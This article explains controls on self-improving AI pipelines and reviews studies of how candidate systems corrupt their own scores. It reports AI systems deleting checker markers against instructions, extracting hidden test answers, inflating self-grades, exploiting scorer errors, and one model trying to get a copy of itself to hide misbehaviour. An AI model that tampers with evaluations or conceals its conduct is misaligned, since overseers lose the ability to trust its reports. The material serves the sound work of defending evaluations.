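# Independent evaluation, candidate quotas, signed artifacts and canary releases as controls on self-modifying AI pipelines

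## How a self-modifying pipeline works and where the controls sit

A self-modifying AI pipeline is a process that proposes changes to an AI system, tests the changed versions and uses the best of them as the starting point for the next round. Companies and researchers have built such pipelines for coding agents, customer-service agents and the language models inside them. They are appealing because a machine can write and test far more variants overnight than a team of engineers could. Their weakness is that the system being tested may be able to influence the test. For example, a coding agent that can edit files may be able to edit the ones that hold its grades, and nobody could tell from the scores alone whether it had done this or become better at programming. Because each round builds on the last, one mistaken acceptance also affects every later version built on it.

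Researchers and engineers have proposed four controls. A developer can have a separate evaluator run the test, cap the number of versions the pipeline may try, sign the files it produces, and release each new version to a small share of users before the rest.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a company wants to improve a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness. The harness is the code that controls the model's prompts, tools, memory and search. Every night, a pipeline makes 100 changed versions of the agent and tests each one on 500 programming tasks. The accepted version, called the incumbent, passes 300 of them (60%).

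The round starts with the candidate generator, which proposes changes and is usually an AI agent itself. It reads the results of earlier rounds, such as which tasks the incumbent failed and which edits helped or hurt. It then writes a candidate, which is a changed version of the agent. One candidate might have a new instruction to run the code before submitting it, and another might have a better tool for searching files. The scorer then grades each candidate. A scorer can be a program that runs unit tests, a second model that reads the answers, or a person with a marking guide. The evaluator is the party or system that owns the scorer and the test data and runs the test. The gate comes last, and consists of the rule for replacing the incumbent and the code that applies it. The simplest gate promotes the top candidate if it beats the incumbent. If the best of tonight's hundred candidates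 passes 330 tasks, or 66%, it becomes the incumbent, and tomorrow's hundred will all be modified versions of it.

Gates in working systems often require more than a high score. In *HarnessX* (2026), a system that rewrites harness code, every candidate comes with a manifest listing the edited components, the intended effect, and the tasks that should improve or get worse. A stage called the Critic compares the manifest with the logs. A deterministic gate then checks that the manifest is complete, the configuration is in standard form, the candidate builds and runs where such a test applies, and tasks that passed before still pass.

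Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, write a round in symbols. At round $t$ the system has a state $S_t$, which covers the hardware and basic software it runs on, its stored memories, skills and tools, and the weights of its model (the numbers that training adjusts). An updater $U_t$ takes that state and some experience $X_t$ and produces a set of candidate changes. An evaluator $J_t$, in the role of the scorer above, guides the selection of one change, $\Delta_t^{*}$, and a final function applies it:

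$$S_{t+1} = F(S_t, \Delta_t^{*})$$

This process does not guarantee that the selected change is an improvement, as the paper notes. $U$ and $J$ have subscripts because in some loops the generator and the scorer also change between rounds.

### What a round can change

The lightest changes alter only text, either the agent's prompts or the memory where it keeps notes and reusable skills. These changes are easy to make, and their effects are easy to underestimate. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One gives an unsafe answer and saves nothing. The other saves the method as a skill, earns a high task score and reuses the skill in later work, and a model trained on that work may learn the same shortcut.

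Changes to harness code go further because they can add tools or reorder the agent's workflow. The Darwin Gödel Machine works at this level, evolving an agent's code and judging it by benchmark results. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note that people can inspect and edit a harness from outside, and that the agent can edit it too. They also rank changes by how long they last. Harness changes accumulate indefinitely, whereas a revised answer disappears when the episode ends.

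Changes to the weights are the hardest to review. An engineer can read the edited lines of a prompt or a program, but a training run changes parameters across the model and can affect behaviour in situations far removed from the training examples. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production loop that retrains a customer-service model at Keeta, a food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. The in-house model handles part of the live traffic. An external frontier model inspects the conversations and identifies which failures were the in-house model's fault, and those failures are used in the next round of training. Over five iterations, the rate of bad cases found in inspection fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model the company wanted to replace. User satisfaction went from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4 to 1.7 points above it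 in the latest period. These are the company's own results. The team kept training failures and test cases separate, but inspection was used both to select training failures and to measure part of the results. The satisfaction figure is therefore more independent evidence, and it also improved.

### Fixed scorers, changing scorers and human approval

Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-improvement, mainly by what happens to the scorer. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external standard. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement, leaving no fixed external standard. The nightly loop is bounded if tonight's winner has no effect on tomorrow's 500 tasks or the code that marks them. If the winner may rewrite the marking code, a score of 66% tonight and 70% next week may not be comparable, because the scoring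 may have changed. Gong and colleagues suggest keeping the old versions and rescoring them with both the old scorer and the new one. If the two scorers give an unchanged agent different marks, the difference comes from the change in scoring.

A scorer can stop being an effective control even when none of its code changes. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that a candidate can change how later evidence is produced, for example by changing a retrieval policy or the format in which its output reaches the evaluator.

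Pipelines also differ in the role people play. In some, a person reviews every change. In others, scoring is automatic, and people audit the outcomes and control deployment. CARE belongs to this second group because training runs automatically but a person approves each release. A closed loop proposes, scores and adopts changes without a person approving each one. Nearly all the work in Chen and colleagues' survey is bounded and keeps people in the auditing role. They found few closed loops, and they regard the closed loop that rewrites its own definition of "better" as the most consequential type. They acknowledge that their sample is limited because practice inside the leading AI companies is visible only through what those companies publish.

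Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the most detailed numbers of this sort. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means AL4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, but none of the measured work reached AL5, where an AI system would find a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involved. The 26% is therefore a share of supervised research tasks, not the share of Anthropic's development that runs in closed loops. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude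 now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that there is no standard method for this measurement and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk.

People still set the priorities. Chen and colleagues, citing Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, describe AI systems as far along in carrying out research but still limited in choosing which problems matter. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising and humans keep control of direction, and that human code review is already a bottleneck at the company. The volume of agent activity makes that bottleneck plausible. Mint reports about 30,000 agents working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and more than a billion agent decisions in August. An automatic monitor checked actions before execution and blocked about one decision in 47,000.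 About 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. People can't approve each step at that scale, so much of the checking has to run as code.

### Where the controls act

Independent evaluation gives control of the scorer and its 500 tasks to a party or system that the candidate generator cannot alter. A candidate quota limits how many candidates the pipeline may generate, test or promote in a period, so that 100 a night cannot become 10,000 without someone's agreement. Signed artifacts make it possible to check that the files going into use are the ones that passed the test. The pipeline computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if a file changes, and the evaluator signs an attestation that the version with that digest passed. A canary release gives the new version a small share of real work before wider use, with a rule for withdrawing it.

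None of these controls can replace another. Lonkar, who combines a separate audit with fixed permission checks and a canary, writes that "a canary cannot repair an invalid statistical comparison". A good statistical result also cannot make up for a missing permission check. Lonkar, the framework's sole author, tested it in simulation and not on a real agent, but this part of the argument does not depend on the simulation.

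Independent evaluation rests on an idea much older than AI, which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) call separation of privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A lock that needs two keys is more secure than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. A companion principle, least privilege, gives every program only the access its job requires. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) adds a similar principle from accounting, separation of duties. A company has different people order goods, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise payment, so that a false payment takes collusion. In the nightly loop, whoever proposes a candidate therefore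 does not also certify it.

In *VibeServe* (2026), a pipeline in which agents write software for running language models, one agent writes the code, another judges whether it is correct, and a third measures its speed only after the code has passed the judge. The writing agent can read the checker but cannot edit it. Writing and judging are separated because an agent that did both could weaken its own correctness criteria to get a difficult optimisation through. *HarnessX* separates these roles only partly. A single model plans, writes and criticises the edits, so the deterministic gate is the only unconditional check outside that model.

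Saltzer and Schroeder also show how to examine such a division. To find out whether a user named O'Hara can reach a file, an examiner first checks whether he has access, then whether he can change the list of people who have access, then whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. For the nightly loop, the examiner would check whether a candidate can edit the scorer, the permissions on the scorer, or the code that sets those permissions.

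Gong and colleagues sort the controls on self-improving systems more broadly:

- Modification boundaries fix what a system may change. A coding agent might add skills but have no power to touch its security tests or widen its own permissions.
- Pre-commit gating keeps a candidate apart from the active system until tests of its safety and performance are complete.
- Independent verification and authorisation separates the power to approve from the power to propose. Where the proposed change affects the scorer or the updater, approval stays with an authority that the change cannot modify or replace.
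- Lineage traceability and recovery links each accepted version to its source, its test evidence and whatever later depends on it, so that engineers can find and repair what inherited a fault.

Independent evaluation draws on both boundaries and verification. Signatures can make lineage records trustworthy, and a canary release extends gating into live use. The scheme has no counterpart to the candidate quota, since it deals with the changes that get through rather than how many attempts the generator has. The case for a quota is statistical. The paper is a preprint that organises existing work and does not test how well any of these controls performs.

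### Luck, flawed scores and interference

Take the winner that scored 66% against the incumbent's 60%. Lonkar's framework separates the parts of such a gap. One part is the real improvement, as a trusted reference procedure would measure it across the whole range of tasks. Another is bias, the extra amount by which the everyday scorer favours this candidate over the incumbent. The remainder is luck:

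observed gap = real improvement + scorer bias + chance error

Scores vary by chance even when nothing in the pipeline is faulty. If every attempt at a task has an independent 60% chance of success, the standard deviation of a score on 500 tasks is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. Of 100 candidates that are no better than the incumbent, about one in six would score above 62%. Increasing the number of tasks to 5,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.7 points.

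Optimising against a flawed score produces bias. If the scorer rewards something other than good programming, such as code that handles the test cases and fails on everything else, the loop selects for it. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and it can come about through selection alone. In an example from Gong and colleagues, two equally likely proposals have harmful-action rates of 0.10 and 0.30, an average of 0.20. A gate that always picks the second raises the rate by ten percentage points, to 0.30, even though the generator never favoured that proposal. Adding tasks marked by the same flawed scorer makes the score more precise but does not remove the bias.

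The sum does not cover deliberate interference, in which a candidate, the generator or a person with access alters the scorer, its inputs or its records. When the pipeline's own agents do this to raise a score, it is score tampering, a form of reward hacking that Gong and colleagues distinguish from exploiting a gap between the score and the goal. Lonkar's guarantees hold only if the test samples are fresh and the reference procedure is valid. An agent can break the first condition by reading the test cases in advance, or the second by rewriting the reference results, and the calculation will still look normal.

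## How candidates corrupt a score they can influence

A candidate can raise its score without getting better at its work. It can change the scorer or the logs and inputs that the scorer reads, or find out the answers before the test. If the scorer is a language model, the candidate can produce wrong answers that the model marks as correct. A candidate can also benefit from a mistake in the scorer without altering anything. Researchers have documented all of these, mostly in small experiments or single runs of their own systems.

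### Why picking the top score selects for bias

Leave chance error out of Lonkar's sum for now, although the gate favours lucky candidates too, and the measured gain of candidate $i$ over the incumbent is

$$M_i = Q_i + B_i$$

where $Q_i$ is the real improvement and $B_i$ is the bias. The gate sees only the total, in which a point of bias counts as much as a point of real improvement. The winner's bias is therefore higher, on average, than the bias of a candidate picked at random.

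How much higher depends on which of the two varies more. If quality and bias are independent and both follow a normal distribution around zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected share of bias in the winner's measured gain is

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

Bias makes up a fifth of the winner's apparent gain when quality varies by 2 points and bias by 1, and four fifths when bias varies by 4 points instead.

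Tampering usually produces a more uneven pattern, in which most candidates have no bias and a few have a great deal. Suppose that the real gains of the nightly hundred average zero and vary by about 2 points, and that 2% of candidates inflate their score by 20 points. On the 500-task test, that is credit for 100 tasks they did not solve. The best honest candidate out of a hundred will typically gain about 5 points, so an inflater wins almost every time there is one. The chance that there is at least one among 100 candidates is

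$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

If each candidate has a 2% chance of inflating its score, the chance that at least one of 10 does so is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. With 100 candidates, the average candidate's score is inflated by 0.4 points and the average winner's by about 17. The developer also loses real progress, because an inflater's win has little to do with its real quality, and on average it is only about 1 point better than the incumbent. These figures assume that candidates inflate independently. Candidates written by one generator from the same notes may share a trick, in which case some nights will have many inflaters and more nights will have none than if they were independent.

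Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of selection. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and also judged them. Unit tests hidden from the judge showed which programs worked. For a single program, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true rate. When the judge chose the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked barely moved, from 27% to 29%. Zhou did no training between the two measurements, so the whole increase came from selection.

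### Changing the scorer

A system that grades itself has complete control over its score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies this case. "Wireheading" means taking control of a reward signal instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively.

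Their argument for why training should lead there is short. Let the reward in each round lie between 0 and 1, and let future rewards count for less by a factor $\gamma$ per round. Suppose that one action, such as awarding oneself full marks, always yields 1, while honest work yields at most $r$ on average, with $r$ below 1. Taking full marks every round is worth

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

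A system that works honestly for one round, scoring $r$, and then does whatever scores highest can get a total of at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This is at least $1 - r$ less than it would get by taking the full-marks action every round. Since $1 - r$ is positive, working honestly in any round lowers the total, however heavily the future counts. The proof assumes that the full-marks action is always available, which is no longer true if the scorer is out of the system's reach.

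Africa and Ting then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news stories in one sentence. They set up the reward in three ways. In the control runs, it came from an external measure of the answer. In the "honest" runs, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the self-grading runs, the model's own grade was the reward.

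When Llama's self-grades set its reward on summaries, the reward reached about 0.95 while its accuracy was near 0.05. In the control runs, both were around 0.20. The self-grades exceeded true accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so more than half of the overstatement was ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward added the rest. Inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20, where right and wrong are clearer. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic while keeping an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can become competent at a task and still corrupt its score. Africa and Ting acknowledge that two models of this size and one very simple form of manipulation are a narrow basis for predictions about larger systems. A coding agent that can edit its scoring code would still have the incentive described in the proof, since it could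 get full marks whatever its programs did.

### Changing the logs the scorer reads

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the pipeline that evolves a coding agent's code, corrupted a score without altering the scorer. The problem began with the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes invented tool use when its context grew very long. It wrote a command and a plausible result as ordinary text without running the command. In one case it produced a log of passing unit tests although no tests had run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, assigned the pipeline to fix this fault in itself.

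Each new version of the agent attempted three programming tasks. For each task, it could earn up to one point for logs without invented tool use, and up to one more for really using tools in all its calls to the model. To detect invented tool use, the harness wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool ran. The checker looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they could only be imitations.

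Over 150 iterations, one version scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had first improved the recording of tool calls and then begun deleting tool text that matched no real call. Another version reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. It had removed the markers the checker looked for, against explicit instructions, so the checker found nothing and reported success. A gate that promotes the top score would have chosen this version over the one that scored 1.67. The cheat also took fewer steps to find, which is a further advantage when the search budget is limited.

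The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent while it modified itself. They saw this kind of hacking more often when they left the code visible, though they give no rates. Hiding the code could not protect the markers, because the harness produced them and the agent's task was to rewrite the harness. Sakana AI co-developed the system, and its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, credits the recorded history of every change with making the case easy to catch. It adds that preventing such attempts needs more work.

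### Learning the answers

A candidate that knows what a test expects can pass it with little of the ability the test was meant to measure. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, saw this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR counts both as cheating, along with any other strategy that exploits bugs in the test environment or breaks the rules of the task.

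METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
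| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same in all three rows. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic, and notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The interval is enormous when the cheating attempts are left out because this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

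The same choice arises each time a gate scores a candidate, but the gate can apply a rule only to cheating it detects. Undetected cheating counts as a success, so the bottom row of the table always applies to an automatic gate with no detection.

### Persuading a model that acts as judge

Developers often use a language model as the judge, because it can score work that has no answer key. Zhou tested what happens when a model trains against such a judge. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered each grade-school maths problem several times and judged its own attempts without a reference answer. Training pushed it towards the attempts it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. Zhou kept a separate answer key that was not used for judging or training.

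After two iterations, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 72% to 94%. True accuracy stayed at about 20%. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects, the difference between pass rate and accuracy is

$$(1-a)f - a\,m$$

Training left $a$ almost unchanged but raised $f$ from 65% to about 91%. By the formula, the gap can never exceed $1-a$, because only wrong answers can be wrongly accepted. In a comparison run, Zhou rewarded the model for matching the answer key and kept everything else the same. The judge's pass rate showed no such inflation in that run, so the inflation came from using the judge as the reward, not from the training method.

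The new wrong answers were tidy, shorter on average than the earlier ones, and arithmetically wrong. Judges from other companies also accepted wrong answers more often, with a Llama judge's rate rising from 48% to 57% and a Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. Adding judges gives little protection when they all tend to accept the same kinds of errors. A panel of three judges from different model families, all of which had to agree, still passed 55% of wrong answers. Training against the panel itself made the problem worse, and a larger Qwen judge that had no part in the training went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

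Changing the order of the judge's work helped far more. A judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, it accepted 1.2%, in a test on 128 problems. This only works if the judge can solve the problem. On the programming tasks, the smallest judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and committing to an answer first widened its gap from 59 points to 64.

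The 74-point headline gap comes from a setting Zhou built to expose the effect, in which the required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning and kept accuracy low. When the model could reason at length, accuracy was 76–88% and the gap shrank to 9–13 points. The study is a single-author preprint, but its comparison runs make the direction of the effect hard to explain in any other way.

### Profiting from a scorer's mistakes

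*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents search for solutions to research problems, each working for up to an hour with its own code. In four cases the agents gamed the system's scorers, usually within a single iteration. The candidates were solutions, not new versions of the agent, but a scorer still decided which of them the search would build on.

- One task asked for the smallest neural network that could add ten-digit numbers and scored entries by their number of parameters. In 2.5 minutes an agent "reached one parameter" by turning four of the network's weights into constants in the program, which the scorer did not count. Strict counting put the true figure at five.
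- A task on quantum error-correcting codes gave partial credit for near misses. The formula was so generous that a larger code, which nobody had confirmed, outscored a smaller code that worked.
- In a search for planets, agents looked through telescope data for transits, the slight dimming of a star as a planet crosses in front of it. They submitted "transits" with a depth of 500% to 1,200%, although a star cannot lose more than 100% of its light.
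- Ganesan tightened that scorer, and an agent then noted that the extra credit lay in events that appear only once or twice, which had no cap. It submitted 240 single events and 39 double ones.

Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat the solution they started from. In eight of those 39, the gain came wholly or partly from a scorer that Ganesan later had to fix, so about one apparent improvement in five was doubtful. Ganesan is the sole author and was testing his own system, so the figure describes his scorers more than scorers in general.

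Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, had coding agents rewrite the skills of a simulated household robot over 123 rounds. The target task was to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. For much of the run, the evaluator mistakenly counted an object as reachable if it lay within 0.85 metres of the base of the robot's arm. The rewritten approach skill came to park the robot almost exactly at that limit. Wang counted 276 "reachable" successes at distances between 0.849 and 0.850 metres, but the arm could not reach the object in the grasps that followed.

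The pipeline accepted 57 changes to its library of skills, and the robot completed the fridge task in none of 486 attempts. The distance rule was only one of the causes, as the robot often failed earlier, at finding the top shelf. Some of the accepted changes also rested on very weak evidence. Twenty-two neither won nor lost any comparison on fresh scenes and were accepted because they fixed recorded failures that the agent had already seen, which is a mild form of learning the answers. Wang does not call the parking behaviour reward hacking in the adversarial sense, because the agent met the evaluator's criterion and the criterion was wrong. The distinction makes no difference to the gate, since the score went up while the robot still could not pick up the mustard.

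### How later rounds inherit a false score

An inflated score on a single test is one wrong number, which a later test may correct. In a loop, the score also determines which candidates come next. Suppose an inflater wins with a measured gain of 20 points and no real improvement. The next hundred candidates are modified versions of it, and most will keep whatever produced the 20 points. Its score also becomes the one to beat. A candidate that removes the inflation, by design or by accident, loses 20 points. If real gains have a standard deviation of about 2 points, it would need a gain ten standard deviations above average to make up the loss, so the gate will almost always reject the repair and keep the fault.

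Small batches only slow this down. With 10 candidates a night, the chance of an inflater is 18% on one night, but ten nights produce a hundred candidates and the chance is back at 87%. An 18% risk can be acceptable for a test that the developer runs once, but probably not for a loop that runs every night for a month.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of earlier versions and gives each one some chance of being selected as a parent, rather than always building on the top scorer. A version with a falsely high score therefore can't take over completely, and ancestors that didn't cheat remain available if someone discovers the problem. But selection still favours high scores, so a version with an inflated score will, on average, have more descendants than its real performance justifies.

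False records can spread in the same way as false scores. According to Sakana AI, the invented log of passing tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine was fed back to the agent, which later took it as proof that its changes had passed. In Wang's experiment no agent falsified anything, but a fault in the harness filed 88 proposals containing requests for new research as if they were ordinary code changes. The pipeline rejected them and recorded them as failed attempts. Agents in later rounds read that history and declined 15 times to work on one of the robot's main problems, saying the request was already on file. More rounds do not necessarily correct such errors. When Zhou extended the self-judging experiment to five iterations, the judge's pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained roughly flat.

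### Whether better models will stop doing this

The problem may fade as models improve, because a model that can solve the task has less to gain from faking it, and developers can train models to follow the spirit of an instruction. Some recent evidence supports this. The agents in the Infinity Machine ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a current model, and several reported errors in Ganesan's test set-up instead of exploiting them. In two of the four cases of gaming he found, the agents' own reports described the exploit before he noticed it in the scores. He saw no attempt to read hidden test data or escape the isolated environment, although he did not search the records systematically for such attempts.

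Zhou's results are also somewhat better for more capable models. The gap cannot exceed $1-a$, so a model with 90% accuracy can have a gap of at most 10 points. Training against a judge does not always lead to inflation. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the judge's pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. Africa and Ting found little or no grade inflation on arithmetic and film reviews when the grade had no effect on the reward.

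Developers have little reason to run a self-improvement pipeline on tasks that the incumbent already solves 90% of the time. They want gains on the tasks it mostly fails, where the score has more room to rise. GPT-5.6 Sol, a new and very capable model, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested on its standard agent harness. METR cautions that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect that rate, so the result does not prove that capability causes cheating, but it is evidence against the idea that greater capability eliminates it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Greenblatt and two METR researchers found about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It describes days of coordinated work to make an evaluation's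 scorer accept cheats.

Wang argues that a stronger agent will find an evaluator's errors sooner. His agents ran on strong models, first GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra, but he changed the harness over the same period and had no comparison runs, so the claim is plausible but untested.

A fall in observed cheating would also be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since a developer that catches these cases would probably catch worse ones. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An evaluator needs deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model has stopped cheating or become better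 at hiding it, and a test before release does not provide that access.

Generating more candidates can cancel out a real improvement in their behaviour. Suppose that better training cuts the share of inflaters from 2% to 0.2%. With 100 candidates a night, the chance of at least one inflater falls from 87% to 18%. If the developer then raises the batch to 1,000 candidates, because the new model seems trustworthy and computing has become cheaper, the chance returns to about 87%.

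## Keeping the scorer out of the generator's reach

Training a model to cheat less does not remove the opportunity to cheat. A developer can remove it by keeping the scorer, the test data and the records where neither the candidate generator nor the candidate can change them. Locking the folder that holds them is not enough, because the candidate still has to run, produce output and receive a score, and each of these steps can provide a way to reach the scorer.

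### One round with a separate evaluator

In the nightly loop, the separation takes six steps, each of which withholds some permission.

1. Freeze the candidate. After submission, neither the generator nor the candidate may edit the files. Otherwise the version that passes the test may differ from the version that goes into use.
2. Copy it to a clean environment. The evaluator starts a fresh machine or container, copies in only the submitted files, and withholds network access and write access to everything outside a working folder. The candidate then cannot use answers saved during an earlier run, test software that the generator altered, or help from outside.
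3. Run it on held-out data. The candidate sees each task only when it has to solve it, and it never sees the expected answer, which stays with the evaluator. This prevents it from learning the answers, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted source code that stated one.
4. Let the evaluator record what happened. The candidate may produce output but may not write to the log that the scorer reads. This rules out the Darwin Gödel Machine's trick of removing the markers that the checker looked for.
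5. Return limited feedback. The generator receives a total score, or only the decision, and not the result of each held-out task. With the full results, it could add special handling for every task the incumbent failed, and the score would rise without any general improvement.
6. Let separate code apply the gate. The generator may not edit the threshold, the incumbent's recorded score or the command that puts a version into use, so a candidate that failed the test cannot promote itself.

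Two problems remain after all six steps because the evaluator still has to read the candidate's output. Without breaking any access rule, a candidate can produce output that sways a judge model or that scores too high because of an error in the scorer.

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model rewrites marked blocks of a program to raise a score. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises users to put the scoring logic in a separate file that the model cannot see, and to compare the code outside the marked blocks with the original to confirm that nothing there has changed. Some of the other recommended checks take very little work. A function that returns different outputs for the same input may be exploiting randomness, and one that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answer.

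Google Cloud's guidance uses held-out data only after the experiment, to validate the winners. By then, a false gain from an early round may have spread through all the later ones. The guidance also covers a problem that isolation does not solve. When a score is a weighted sum of several goals, the search may optimize one and ignore the rest. The user then has to adjust the weights, which may take two or three trial runs.

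### Selecting on a score the candidate never sees

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that improves the code of a research agent and uses held-out data in every round. The team tested it at Weco AI, which develops the agent.

AIDE² consists of two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a measure to improve, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model. The agent edits the program, reads a public score and edits again until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both its own model calls and the cost of running its programs. It then hands in one solution, and the evaluation code scores that solution on private data. If $p_t(a)$ is the private score of the solution that agent $a$ hands in on task $t$, the agent's grade is the average of these scores over all $T$ tasks:

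$$\text{grade}(a) = \frac{p_1(a) + p_2(a) + \dots + p_T(a)}{T}$$

The outer loop improves the research agent. A second agent, the candidate generator, reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the incumbent's code. The new version works through the same tasks and replaces the incumbent if its grade is higher.

A trick that raises a candidate's public score doesn't help the candidate unless its private score rises too. The fixed budget also prevents a new version from looking better only because it ran more experiments. But the private scores are hidden only from the candidates. The generator receives the grade of each working version, and its reviewing component explores the files that the evaluation leaves behind.

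The main run took eight days and produced 100 versions, the starting agent and 99 proposed rewrites. The gate accepted seven of the rewrites, and the incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human engineering, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. It also served as the generator, running on Claude Opus 4.7. Every candidate ran on Gemini 3 Flash, so the gains came from the harness. In two further runs, the gate accepted two and four rewrites.

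Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so a gate using only that score would have ranked them above it. Some had probably fitted the public data too closely, and others may have been lucky.

Luck also affects the private grade. Srikanth and colleagues consider differences of 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between repeated runs, and the seven accepted gains average only about 0.011. One or more of these gains may therefore be false, and the researchers acknowledge that a single false acceptance can send the later search in the wrong direction.

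The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains tasks in real research code. In WeatherBench 2, the agents improved a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem absent from the selection tasks. Higher scores are better on all four, and each figure comes with one standard error.

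| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Version 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Version 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final version outperformed the starting agent on every benchmark, so the loop's gains carried over beyond its own test. The claim that it matches or exceeds the human-built agent holds, but its lead is clear only on ALE-Bench. The two agents are level on FML-Bench and about one standard error apart on MLE-Bench, and the WeatherBench 2 result comes from one task and three runs. Most of the progress outside ALE-Bench had happened by version 47.

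### Why reward hacking fell

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the loop had produced agents that cheat more. They asked the agents to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor, and let them see only a speed test of each kernel in isolation. The researchers then ran the kernels in real training programs. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel showed a speedup of more than 2% in the isolated test but then crashed in training or kept less than half of that speedup.

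Across 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program, the rate fell from 55% (21 pairs) for the starting agent to 39% for version 47 and 32% (12 pairs) for the final version. The human-built agent's rate was also 39%.

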